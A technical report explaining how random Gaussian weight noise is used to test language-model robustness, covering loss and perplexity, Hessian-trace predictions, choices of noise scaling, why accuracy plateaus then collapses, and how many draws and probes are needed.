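# Random weight noise as a test of language model robustness, and where the quadratic approximation fails

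## Weight noise, loss and curvature

Weight noise is a set of random Gaussian numbers that an experimenter adds to the parameters of a trained neural network before evaluating it, without retraining. For a language model, the evaluation usually measures how well the model still predicts text. The less the noise worsens its predictions, the more robust the model is in this particular sense. The procedure needs only the weights, a random number generator and a sample of text, so it takes about as much compute as an ordinary evaluation run. For small noise, elementary calculus predicts the average increase in the model's error from the curvature of that error around the trained weights.

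### Loss and perplexity

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, or parameters, which are the millions to many billions of numbers in its matrices. Pre-training sets these weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as repeatedly predicting the next token over an enormous body of text and adjusting all the weights slightly after each batch.

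The adjustments lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. At one position in the text the loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 0.05 has a loss of 3.0 nats at that position, and one that gives it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. Over a text of T tokens, the loss L is the average:

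L = (1/T) · Σ −log p(correct next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L, which expresses the loss on another scale. A loss of 3.0 nats is a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A rise of 0.1 nats multiplies perplexity by about 1.105, whatever the initial loss. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats. Severe weight noise can raise the loss to that level, or higher if the damaged network concentrates its probability on wrong tokens.

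Which of two models appears more sensitive to noise can depend on whether the change is measured in nats or in perplexity. Suppose that noise raises the loss of a model with a perplexity of 20 by 0.10 nats, and the loss of a better model, with a perplexity of 10, by 0.15 nats. The better model is more sensitive in nats but less sensitive in perplexity, which rises by 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the other model. Jurafsky and Martin also caution that perplexity depends on the number of tokens, so it compares models fairly only if they share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

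### A random step in many dimensions

A model with d weights can be treated as a point θ in d-dimensional space, and weight noise moves that point to θ + ε. The experimenter draws each entry of ε independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. This noise is isotropic, meaning ε is equally likely to point in any direction.

The expected squared length of ε is dσ². When d is large, the length is close to σ√d and hardly varies between draws, so choosing σ effectively fixes how far the noise moves the weights. The lecture note *Gaussian Annulus Theorem* shows that, for σ = 1, all but at most 3·exp(−cβ²) of the probability lies between the distances √d − β and √d + β from the center, where c is a fixed positive constant. As d increases, the radius of this shell grows with √d but its thickness stays the same. For a model with 7 billion weights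 and a noise scale of 0.003, the length of the noise is about 251, and two separate draws differ in length by a few thousandths.

The noise's direction is random, but almost every draw is nearly perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance. The noise has a component of typical size σ along a fixed unit vector and a total length of about σ√d, so the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. For 7 billion weights, the cosine is roughly 0.000012, which puts the angle within a thousandth of a degree of 90°. Two independent draws are nearly perpendicular to each other for the same reason.

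Random noise puts only a tiny share of its length into any particular direction, including the most harmful one. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with a worst-case direction in models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Different random directions gave nearly identical results, and the models kept their benchmark scores over a range of distances. The researchers found the worst-case direction by optimization, searching for the weight change of a given length that raises the loss most. The models lost every tested capability at the smallest plotted step in that direction. A noise test therefore samples typical damage, and good behavior under noise is not evidence that harmful directions are absent.

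### Gradient, Hessian and Taylor expansion

How much a small step raises the loss depends on the shape of the loss near θ. Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, sets out the standard tools for describing that shape in a neural network. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight:

gᵢ = ∂L/∂θᵢ

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives. Its entries record how the slope along one weight changes as another weight moves:

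Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

Together these describe curvature in every direction. For a unit vector v, the number vᵀHv is positive if the loss curves upward along v, negative if it curves downward, and zero if the second-order curvature vanishes. Some directions are special in that the Hessian only stretches or shrinks them, and the stretching factor λ is an eigenvalue:

Hv = λv

Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its own direction. The trace of the Hessian adds up the diagonal entries, which gives the same total as adding up all the eigenvalues:

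tr H = Σ Hᵢᵢ = Σ λᵢ

The second-order Taylor expansion puts slope and curvature into one approximation of the loss after a step ε:

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

In a simple example with two weights, the loss L = 50a² + ½b² has its minimum at a = b = 0. The gradient there is zero, and the Hessian H has eigenvalues 100 and 1, so its trace is 101. A step of 0.1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 along a and by 0.005 along b. If both weights receive Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, the average rise is 0.505, which is σ²/2 times the trace. The same formula, σ²/2 · tr H, gives the quadratic prediction for the average rise in a language model's loss under isotropic noise.

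The Hessians of real networks are as lopsided as this one, but far larger. Grosse describes the usual pattern during training as some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and many zeros, because a network with more weights than it needs has directions in which the weights can change without affecting the loss. Even for a small model of 30 million weights, the Hessian would have 9 × 10¹⁴ entries, so researchers don't write it out. They work with products of the Hessian and a vector, which automatic differentiation can calculate using a small multiple of the compute needed to run the network.

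Taylor's theorem guarantees that the error of the second-order formula shrinks faster than the squared length of the step as the step goes to zero, but it doesn't limit the error for a step of any particular size. For example, the loss L = w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, so the quadratic approximation predicts no rise at any noise scale. The true average rise under Gaussian noise is 3σ⁴, which is 0.0003 at σ = 0.1, small enough to overlook, but 3 at σ = 1.

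Much practical work assumes that weight changes stay within this limit. *Sensitivity-LoRA* (2025), for instance, uses the diagonal of the Hessian to decide how to distribute trainable capacity across a model's weight matrices during fine-tuning, and drops the higher-order terms because it takes the weight change to be sufficiently small. A noise test does not make this assumption, so the experimenter can raise σ to find where the formula fails.

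### Why anyone perturbs weights

Developers usually change a model after pre-training. They may fine-tune it by training it further on new data, quantize it by rounding each weight to a coarser grid of values to save memory, or prune it by removing some of the weights. Imperfect hardware can also change the weights, since a chip that stores them as analog physical quantities reproduces them inexactly. Any of these changes can damage something the model could do before. One starting point for Chen and colleagues is a 2023 result by Qi and colleagues, who found that a single pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions, made a safety-trained model give harmful responses far more often.

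Random noise is the simplest stand-in for all these changes. It has one setting, σ, whereas fine-tuning requires choosing a dataset, a learning rate and a stopping point. Anyone can repeat the test on any model whose weights are available. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) study Gaussian noise as a "simple generic modification" before turning to fine-tuning, which they grant may change the weights in a more structured manner. That difference matters because a training update follows a gradient, and a random draw almost never points in that direction. Noise resembles rounding error fairly well, since rounding error is small, bounded and largely unrelated to the loss.

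The idea that a good solution should tolerate imprecise weights is much older than large language models. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented an algorithm that searches for such solutions in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), and worked out the theory at length in *Flat Minima* (1997). They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They imagined a box around a given set of weights, where the length of each side is how much the corresponding weight can vary without changing the network's outputs by more than a small tolerance. A sharp minimum has a tiny box and needs highly precise weights, while many of the weights in a flat minimum can be imprecise.

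Hochreiter and Schmidhuber were interested in generalization, meaning performance on examples outside the training set. A weight that can lie anywhere in a wide interval takes fewer bits to write down, one fewer each time the interval doubles. By the principle of minimum description length, which favors the shortest adequate description of the data, a network that takes few bits to describe is simple and should overfit less. They therefore added a penalty to the training error that favored large boxes. In one experiment they trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy points, on a task where the lowest possible error was 9.27%. The networks with ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, and the flat-minimum networks 0.00 to 0.25 points. The result is clear, but it comes from a toy problem and concerns generalization rather than damage.

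The noise test uses the same geometry for a different purpose, which is to examine what happens to a finished model when its weights move. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber recognized this use, noting that one of their two flatness conditions was a "fault tolerance condition" and citing work on fault tolerance going back to 1990. More recently, Chen and colleagues described a related idea, "basins" around the trained weights in which benchmark scores stay nearly unchanged under random noise.

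### What the noise changes

Robustness to changes in the weights differs from robustness to changes in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin stress that prompting doesn't change the weights, only the context and the network's internal activations. A model could in principle tolerate a good deal of weight noise and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

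Chen and colleagues propose a link between tolerance of weight changes and tolerance of input changes. The first layer of a language model multiplies its input x by a matrix W. Changing the matrix by δ_W produces Wx + δ_W x, and changing the input by δₓ produces Wx + Wδₓ. These results are equal when δ_W x = Wδₓ, so a model that tolerates every weight change up to some size must also tolerate the input changes that have the same effect. The researchers call this analysis heuristic. It considers only the first layer and does not extend to attacks that alter how the text splits into tokens, such as random capitalization. It also assumes that the model tolerates every weight change up to a given size, whereas a noise test samples only typical ones.

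Noise can also be added outside the weights, and the resulting formulas look similar. *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an average rise in loss of σ²/2 times a Hessian trace, but for noise on the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Here σ is the size of the logit noise and the Hessian contains second derivatives with respect to the logits, so neither σ nor the trace is comparable with its counterpart in a weight-noise test.

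In this report, the model is evaluated immediately after noise is added to its weights, so the rise in loss is due to the noise alone. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) instead perturbs the weights in the middle of pre-training and then continues training. At a sensitive checkpoint, a weight perturbation of 10⁻⁵ left the validation loss close to that of the unperturbed run, but after 200 more steps it had changed 35.7% of the model's top predictions and 16.2% of its benchmark answers. Those figures include the effect of the later training on the initial perturbation.

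The rise in loss would be most useful if it helped developers predict which of two models will better survive later changes. The findings do not obviously agree. Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity grows during pre-training, while Chen and colleagues report that basins widen during training. Springer and colleagues also found that at large noise scales the loss rises well above the quadratic prediction, which raises the question of why a prediction based on curvature at the trained weights underestimates the increase by so much.

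## How the noise test is run, and the choices that change its result

To measure sensitivity, an experimenter compares a model's loss before and after adding weight noise:

1. Choose a text that the model did not see in training, and record the unmodified model's loss on it.
2. Draw a Gaussian number for every weight.
3. Multiply these numbers by the noise scale and add them to the weights.
4. Measure the loss on the same text and subtract the original loss.
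5. Restore the original weights, then repeat with fresh draws and with other noise scales.
6. Plot the average rise in loss against the noise scale.

Published tests differ in how they scale the noise, what they measure after adding it, and how many random noise samples they draw. Any of these choices can change which of two models looks more fragile.

### Setting up the measurement

The test must use the same text before and after adding noise, because the loss varies widely from token to token. If the loss at a single position has a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over 100,000 independent positions has a standard error of about 0.01 nats, which could exceed the effect of mild noise. Using the same text cancels most of this variation. Springer and colleagues use held-out web text from C4, the corpus on which they trained their small models. Models with different training data are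 harder to compare, since the test text may resemble one model's training data more than another's.

Low numerical precision can also distort the measurement. Developers often release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to such a weight usually leaves it unchanged. Tests with very small noise therefore need 32-bit arithmetic.

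Some experimenters draw the noise once and multiply it by a range of noise scales, which moves the model along a straight line in weight space. Springer and colleagues do this to compare measured loss with the quadratic approximation, and Chen and colleagues do it for their plots. The loss curve is smooth because every point shares the same random numbers. However, the loss along a single line has a slope at the starting point, which disappears only in the average over many draws. Moving the same distance in both directions and averaging the two losses removes the slope exactly. Chen and colleagues swept both directions with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, and found the curve nearly symmetric.

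The experimenter must also decide which parameters receive noise. Besides the large matrices inside its layers, a language model has an embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and an unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into scores for tokens. These two can hold most of the parameters in a small model, so leaving them out would change the test considerably.

### How much noise each weight receives

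Chen and colleagues use the same σ for every weight, regardless of the weight's size. At σ = 0.01, a weight of 0.5 typically changes by 2%, while a weight of 0.005 typically changes by 200%. A layer with small weights therefore receives far more noise relative to its weights than a layer with large ones.

Springer and colleagues reject this scaling because it ignores such differences between layers. They set the standard deviation of each layer's noise to σ times that of the layer's weights at initialization, when the weights were still random. If a layer's weights began with a standard deviation of 0.02, σ = 0.1 means noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. They also wanted every checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training) to receive noise of the same size, whether the model had trained on 4 billion tokens or 128 billion. Scaling by the initial weights ensures this because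 those weights are the same for every checkpoint. Noise scaled by the trained weights would have grown whenever those weights grew.

The noise does follow the trained weights in one of two tests by Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a study of how far developers can compress language models. In these formulas, z is a standard Gaussian number, drawn afresh for each weight:

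absolute noise: w → w + σz

relative noise: w → w + σwz

With relative noise, σ is a fraction of each weight's size, so σ = 0.1 changes each weight by about 10%. The researchers tested both kinds of noise on Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints from throughout training. Absolute noise gave more complicated results than relative noise, which they say is probably because the size of the weights changed during training.

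A model whose weights grow during training could become more sensitive to a fixed displacement and less sensitive to a fixed percentage error, or the reverse. Relative noise barely changes weights near zero and doesn't change weights of exactly zero, so it doesn't test what would happen if those weights moved.

Filter normalization is a compromise that Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 for plotting loss surfaces. It groups the weights that feed into one neuron, or one filter in an image network, and scales each group's noise in proportion to the norm of its weights. A small weight therefore gets as much noise as the larger weights in its group, but a group whose weights are all small gets little.

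### The rescaling objection

Many different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Take a network with two weights in a row, so that an input x gives the output w₁w₂x. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a product of 1, and both networks simply return x. If both weights receive independent noise with the same σ, then for x = 1 the variance of the output is

σ²(w₁² + w₂²) + σ⁴

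At σ = 0.1, the variance is about 0.02 for the first network and 1.0 for the second. If the loss is squared error and the correct output is 1, the average rise in loss equals this variance. The second network therefore appears 50 times as sensitive, although both networks compute the same function.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised this objection to flatness measures in general. They considered networks of rectifiers, units that leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Multiplying a rectifier's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 restores the original function. Such rescaling let them build equivalent networks with arbitrarily sharper minima. They were disputing the claim that flat minima explain generalization, but a noise test that uses one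 σ for every weight has the same problem.

Recent language models rarely use plain rectifiers, but many allow the same rescaling. The small models of Springer and colleagues use SwiGLU layers, which multiply two projections of the input together and apply a nonlinear function to only one of them. The other projection enters linearly, so multiplying its matrix by 10 and dividing the layer's output matrix by 10 doesn't change the model's output.

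Relative noise avoids the objection in the two-weight case. Because the noise on each weight is proportional to the weight, the output variance is (w₁w₂)²(2σ² + σ⁴), or about 0.02 for both networks. Scaling the noise by initialization does not help, because that scale stays fixed when the trained weights change.

Filter normalization helps only if all the neurons in a layer are rescaled by the same factor. For example, if a neuron receives two inputs of 1 through two weights of 1, then at σ = 0.1 each weight gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the noise in the neuron's output has a variance of 0.02. If one of the upstream neurons is then rescaled so that it sends 10 through a weight of 0.1, the root-mean-square of the two weights falls only to 0.71. Both weights therefore get noise with a standard deviation of 0.071, but the input of 10 multiplies the noise in one of them by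 10, and the output variance rises to 0.51.

Researchers who measure curvature directly face the same limitation. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a curvature measure by the squared norm of the weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling whole layers. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) argues in response that rescaling neuron by neuron can still change such measures, and describes the general problem as unsolved.

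Rescaling a model neuron by neuron doesn't change the effect of relative noise, but rotating its weights can. As Chen and colleagues mention, one can rotate the query and key matrices in a model's attention layers together without changing its outputs, because the model uses only the products of queries and keys. For example, if a query and a key both have the weights (1, 0), their product is 1. Rotating both by 45° changes the weights to (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the product at 1. At σ = 0.1, relative noise gives the product a variance of 0.020 before the rotation and 0.010 after it. Noise with the same σ for every weight gives 0.020 both times.

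| Noise scaling | Standard deviation of the noise on a weight | Same result after rescaling a layer? | After rescaling one neuron? | After a rotation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One σ (Chen and colleagues) | σ | no | no | yes |
| Initialization (Springer and colleagues) | σ × initial standard deviation of the layer | no | no | yes |
| Filter normalization | σ × root-mean-square weight of the neuron | yes | no | no |
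| Relative (Urdshals and colleagues) | σ × size of the weight | yes | yes | no |

None of the four passes every check, but the objection is weaker in practice than in theory. Dinh and colleagues show that badly scaled equivalents exist, not that training produces them. Most training recipes include weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero and acts harder on larger ones. The sum of squared weights is 2 for (1, 1) and about 100 for (10, 0.1), so weight decay favors the balanced version. Checkpoints from one training run probably have similar scaling, but models from different developers, with different initializations and optimizers, may not. Running the test with both absolute and relative noise takes little extra work and is a useful safeguard, because a ranking that holds under both is less likely to come from scaling alone.

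### Normalization layers

Normalization layers also allow weights to be rescaled without changing the model's outputs. Such a layer divides a vector of activations by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain. If all the matrices that feed into the layer are multiplied by 10, the division removes the factor. Noise of a given σ is then ten times smaller relative to those matrices, and for small noise, their contribution to the rise in loss falls about a hundredfold. In a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, the factor must apply to every matrix whose output is added to the running sum shared by the layers, because the normalization layers act on that sum.

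The result also depends on how the software stores the gains. It can keep them separate or multiply them into the next weight matrix, which is called folding. Urdshals and colleagues fold them in before adding noise. For a gain of 5 and a weight of 0.02, the folded weight is 0.1, and absolute noise with σ = 0.01 changes it by about 0.01. If the gain stays separate, it multiplies the noise on the original weight by 5, so the combined value changes by about 0.05, five times as much for the same model and nominal noise scale. The effect of relative noise depends less on storage. Adding it to both the gain and the weight produces an error about 1.4 times as large as adding it to the folded weight.

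### What to measure after adding the noise

The rise in loss, in nats, is the most direct readout and the one that the quadratic prediction describes. Springer and colleagues report the rise in perplexity instead. The two are related by

rise in perplexity = P₀ · (e^ΔL − 1)

where P₀ is the perplexity before the noise and ΔL is the rise in loss. The choice of perplexity cannot have produced the growth in sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found during pre-training. P₀ falls as a model improves, so the rise in nats must have grown even faster than the rise in perplexity.

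Chen and colleagues published raw losses for a small GPT-2-style model that they trained with AdamW, a common optimizer. These losses show how different the same damage can look. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

| Noise scale σ (weights' own units) | Loss (nats) | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05 | – | – |
| 0.005 | 3.07 | 0.02 | 0.4 |
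| 0.010 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 1.8 |
| 0.015 | 3.29 | 0.24 | 5.7 |
| 0.020 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 19 |
| 0.025 | 4.62 | 1.57 | 80 |
| 0.030 | 6.08 | 3.03 | 416 |
| 0.035 | 7.41 | 4.36 | 1,631 |

Between the last two rows, the rise in loss grows by less than half, while the rise in perplexity nearly quadruples. The collapse therefore looks more sudden in a plot of perplexity on a linear axis than in a plot of loss, and a few badly damaged models can dominate the average perplexity.

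Noise can raise one model's loss more than another's and still leave it lower, so Springer and colleagues plot both the rise and the loss after noise. Chen and colleagues trained another model with a method designed to make it tolerate noise. Its loss was 3.11 without noise and 3.13 at σ = 0.010, a rise of 0.02 nats. The first model's loss rose by 0.08 nats but also reached 3.13, so a user who expects this amount of noise has no reason to prefer the second model.

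The test can also fix the rise in loss and find the noise scale that causes it. Urdshals and colleagues report the critical noise scale at which the loss has risen by 0.5 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.65. They chose this threshold because the loss curves in their quantization experiments bend sharply near it. Other thresholds gave them curves of similar shape. Interpolating in the table above gives a critical noise scale of about 0.018 for a threshold of 0.5 nats, 0.011 for 0.1 nats, and 0.022 for 1 nat.

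The critical noise scale is convenient for comparing models that differ widely in sensitivity, because the same σ may cause no measurable change in a robust model but make a fragile one collapse. But it reduces each model's curve to one point, so if two models' curves cross, which one looks more robust depends on the threshold.

### Why accuracy stays flat and then collapses

Benchmark accuracy, unlike loss, can stay flat under small amounts of noise. Chen and colleagues scored models' written answers as right or wrong, or as safe or unsafe. For Qwen2.5-7B, scores stayed at 0.84 in mathematics and 0.76 in general knowledge up to σ = 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.86 at σ = 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. On a benchmark based on the probabilities the model assigns, the curve was smooth, with no plateau. Chen and colleagues use this difference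 to explain why Peng and colleagues, who measured likelihood in 2024, saw gradual degradation instead of a basin.

The coding scores are less flat than the word "basin" suggests. They fall from 0.88 to 0.74 well before the collapse, which means that the model fails about 23 more of the 164 problems in the HumanEval benchmark. A change of one or two points is only two or three problems and could easily be chance.

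Thresholding can produce a plateau and a cliff even when the damage inside the model grows smoothly. Chen and colleagues use greedy decoding in their study of individual answers, so the model always writes its most probable token. Noise can shrink that token's lead, but the output doesn't change until another token becomes more probable.

A toy calculation shows how sharply the result can depend on the amount of noise. Suppose the best token leads by 2 logits at every step, noise changes this lead by a random amount with standard deviation s, and a 200-token answer fails if any token changes. If the steps are independent, 99% of answers survive at s = 0.5, 65% at s = 0.7 and 1% at s = 1. Doubling s makes almost every answer fail, even though the model's token probabilities change gradually.

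Chen and colleagues reply that thresholding is not the whole explanation. They asked Qwen2.5-7B for help with hacking into a government database, then compared its answer with those of nine copies whose weights had noise added at σ = 0.01. They used greedy decoding, which has no randomness, so any difference had to come from the weights. The wording varied, but all nine copies refused. They call this "semantic stability" and argue that the basin contains models whose answers differ in wording but not in meaning.

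This rules out the simplest version of the thresholding account, in which no token changes inside the basin. The scoring could still act as a threshold, because it reduces each answer to yes or no and so counts many differently worded refusals as identical. A refusal is also an easy case, because its first few words largely determine the outcome, and the noisy answers printed in the paper all begin with the same apology. A long calculation would be a harder test, because one wrong digit can ruin the result.

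Chen and colleagues also find that basins are wider for easier benchmarks, which they connect with a tendency of training to find flatter regions for simple tasks. The basins could also be wider because a model tends to give the correct answer a larger lead on easy questions, and a larger lead takes more noise to overturn.

Accuracy is closer to what a user would notice, while loss reveals damage that has not yet changed any answers. A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that the noise has left the model intact. Accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. Once noise makes a model produce gibberish, a safety score based on refusal phrases falls to zero, whereas one based on harmful content may rise to 100%. Chen and colleagues tested only chat models this way because untuned base models cannot hold a conversation. Springer and colleagues chose perplexity partly because it is smoother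 and less noisy than accuracy, and often more informative for small models. Their models had at most 90 million weights outside the embeddings.

### How many draws are enough

More draws are needed when a few directions account for most of the model's sensitivity. In the earlier example with the loss 50a² + ½b², nearly all the damage comes from a. At σ = 0.1 the average rise is 0.505, but the standard deviation between draws is 0.71, so a single draw is a very unreliable estimate of the average. If 1,000 directions contributed equally, the standard deviation would be only 4.5% of the average. In either case, averaging over n independent draws divides the standard deviation by √n. Using the same draws for two checkpoints of one model can further reduce the error in the difference between them.

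Chen and colleagues plotted one draw per model because each model's curve hardly differed between draws. To show that these plots were typical, they estimated what share of all random directions leaves the benchmark score at its best value. Each draw either does this or doesn't, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the true share is the value at which the probability of getting at least as many successes as observed would be γ/2. They set γ = 0.01, for 99% confidence.

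The bound is loose when there are few draws. Ten successes in ten draws show only that at least 59% of directions are harmless. To claim 90%, an experimenter needs at least 51 draws with no failures. Chen and colleagues report a sample size of 100,000. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, they conclude that over 90% of directions leave the safety score unharmed at σ = 0.01, and over 65% at σ = 0.02.

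With a sample that large, the bound is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the observed share, which leaves little safety margin. If the bound at σ = 0.01 is only just above 90%, nearly one in ten of the sampled directions lowered the score.

The paper's noise scales are hard to reconcile. In the test, most directions are harmless at σ = 0.01, but in the raw scores for the same model, the safety score is constant only up to 0.001 and the coding score is zero by 0.006. The description of the test mentions scales only up to 0.003. Either the figures are in different units or some of them are wrong. The test supports the claim that most random directions behave alike, but its σ = 0.01 is not a reliable measure of how wide the basin is.

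## The quadratic prediction from the Hessian trace

For small isotropic noise, the average rise in loss depends only on the noise scale and the model's Hessian trace. The trace doesn't show which weights matter most or in which direction the loss rises fastest, but neither is needed to calculate the average over random directions.

### From the Taylor expansion to the trace

Written out entry by entry, the second-order expansion around the trained weights is

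L(θ + ε) − L(θ) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

The entries of ε are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Averaging over draws, written E, removes most of the right-hand side:

1. The gradient terms average to zero, because E[εᵢ] = 0.
2. For two different weights, E[εᵢεⱼ] = E[εᵢ] · E[εⱼ] = 0, so the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian drop out.
3. For a weight paired with itself, E[εᵢ²] = σ², so each diagonal entry contributes σ²Hᵢᵢ.

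This leaves the quadratic prediction:

E[L(θ + ε) − L(θ)] ≈ σ²/2 · Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = σ²/2 · tr H

With a trace of 2,000 and a noise scale of 0.01, the predicted rise in loss is 0.0001/2 × 2,000 = 0.1 nats. Doubling the noise scale quadruples the prediction to 0.4 nats. In a model with 7 billion weights, a trace of 2,000 means an average curvature of about 0.0000003 per weight, so the noise noticeably raises the loss only because it moves every weight at once.

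These numbers are realistic. In Chen and colleagues' small GPT-2-style model, loss rose by 0.02 nats at σ = 0.005 and 0.08 nats at σ = 0.010, which matches the quadratic prediction for a Hessian trace of about 1,600. At σ = 0.020, loss rose by 0.63 nats, about twice the predicted 0.32.

The slope cancels in the average, so the derivation doesn't assume that training reached a minimum. This is useful for language models because developers usually stop training before the loss settles, and the test text differs from the training text anyway.

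Springer and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for a loss that is quadratic everywhere, L(θ) = ½θᵀHθ + bᵀθ + c. The average rise is then σ²/2 · tr H at every noise scale. If an experimenter knows the trace accurately and averages over enough draws, any remaining gap between measurement and prediction must come from the third- and higher-order terms of the expansion. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the third-order terms also average to zero and the first correction grows with σ⁴.

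### When the noise differs between weights

If σ differs between weights, the formula needs the covariance matrix of the noise, whose entries are E[εᵢεⱼ]. If Σ now stands for this matrix instead of a sum, the same steps give

expected rise ≈ ½ tr(ΣH)

With isotropic noise, Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For the layer-scaled noise of Springer and colleagues, with s for a layer's initial standard deviation, the prediction is

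expected rise ≈ σ²/2 · (s₁² tr H₁ + s₂² tr H₂ + …)

where H₁ is the part of the Hessian that belongs to the first layer, and so on. Suppose two layers both have a trace of 10,000, but their initial standard deviations were 0.02 and 0.05. At σ = 0.1, the first layer contributes 0.02 nats and the second 0.125 nats. The plain trace would treat the two layers as equally important. It could therefore rank two checkpoints differently from the experiment, even where the quadratic approximation is accurate.

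For relative noise, the prediction is

expected rise ≈ σ²/2 · (w₁²H₁₁ + w₂²H₂₂ + …)

This explains why relative noise avoids the rescaling objection. Making a weight 10 times larger while compensating elsewhere divides its diagonal Hessian entry H by 100, so w²H stays the same. In the earlier two-weight network, with squared error and a target of 1, the Hessian trace is 4 for the weights (1, 1) and about 200 for (10, 0.1), but the sum of w²H over the two weights is 4 in both cases.

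### How far one draw strays from the average

The formula predicts an average over noise draws, but experimenters often plot a single draw. In the quadratic approximation, a draw differs from the average because two terms vary. The gradient term gᵀε has standard deviation σ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The curvature term has standard deviation σ²‖H‖_F/√2, where the Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. The two terms are uncorrelated under Gaussian noise, so their variances add.

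Dividing the spread of the curvature term by its average, σ²/2 · tr H, gives

relative spread = √2 · ‖H‖_F / tr H

The noise scale cancels, so the relative spread depends only on the distribution of the eigenvalues. If k directions share the curvature equally and the rest are flat, the relative spread is √(2/k), which is 141% for one direction, 14% for 100 directions and 1.4% for 10,000.

The eigenvalues of real Hessians are far from equal. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, which typically match the pattern that Grosse describes, with a few large outliers and a bulk near zero. Single draws can vary little despite the outliers, because a large enough number of tiny eigenvalues can make up most of the trace while adding almost nothing to the Frobenius norm.

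Suppose that ten outliers of 50 contribute 500 to a trace of 2,000, and that 1.5 million eigenvalues of 0.001 contribute the other 1,500. The Frobenius norm is about 158, almost all of it from the outliers, and the relative spread is 11%. Without the small eigenvalues, the spread would be 45%. If a single eigenvalue of 1,000 supplied half of the same trace, the spread would be 71%, and one draw would be a poor estimate of the average.

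The near-identical curves that Chen and colleagues obtained from different draws therefore give information about the Hessian, if the noise was small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold. A spread of 5% would require the equivalent of at least 800 equally curved directions. A few directions could still be very sharp, as long as they contributed only a small part of the trace.

The gradient term behaves differently. Relative to the average rise, its spread is

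2‖g‖ / (σ · tr H)

which grows as the noise shrinks. With a gradient of length 0.5 and a trace of 2,000, it is 5% of the average rise at σ = 0.01 but 500% at σ = 0.0001. At the smaller scale, a single draw could easily show the loss falling. Very small noise is where the quadratic approximation works best, but it is also where a one-sided draw is least reliable and averaging both directions matters most.

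### Estimating the trace

Adding up the diagonal entries of a large model's Hessian one at a time would take billions of calculations. The usual method is the Hutchinson estimator, which needs only products of the Hessian with random vectors:

1. Draw a vector z whose entries are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Calculate Hz by differentiating the single number gᵀz with respect to the weights.
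3. Multiply by z again to get the number zᵀHz.
4. Repeat with new vectors, called probes, and average the results.

The average of zᵀHz is the trace because the products zᵢzⱼ average to zero for different weights, as in the noise derivation, and each zᵢ² equals 1. In the earlier example, L = 50a² + ½b², every probe gives 101 because the Hessian is diagonal. Turning the same bowl by 45° gives a Hessian with 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it. Each probe then gives either 200 or 2, and these average to 101.

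Off-diagonal entries therefore cause all the error. The variance of one probe is twice the sum of their squares, which is never more than 2‖H‖_F². With m probes, the relative standard error is at most

√(2/m) · ‖H‖_F / tr H

For the spectrum with ten outlier eigenvalues of 50, this limit is 11% with one probe and 1.1% with 100 probes. Halving the error takes four times as many probes.

A Hessian-vector product takes roughly as much compute as two gradient calculations, or about six ordinary evaluations of the same text. One hundred probes therefore take several times as much compute as a noise test with 100 draws. Memory can be a tighter limit than compute, since a single vector with 7 billion 32-bit entries occupies 28 gigabytes. The Hessian is an average over tokens, so the trace depends on the text, and a fair comparison uses the same text for the trace and the noise test.

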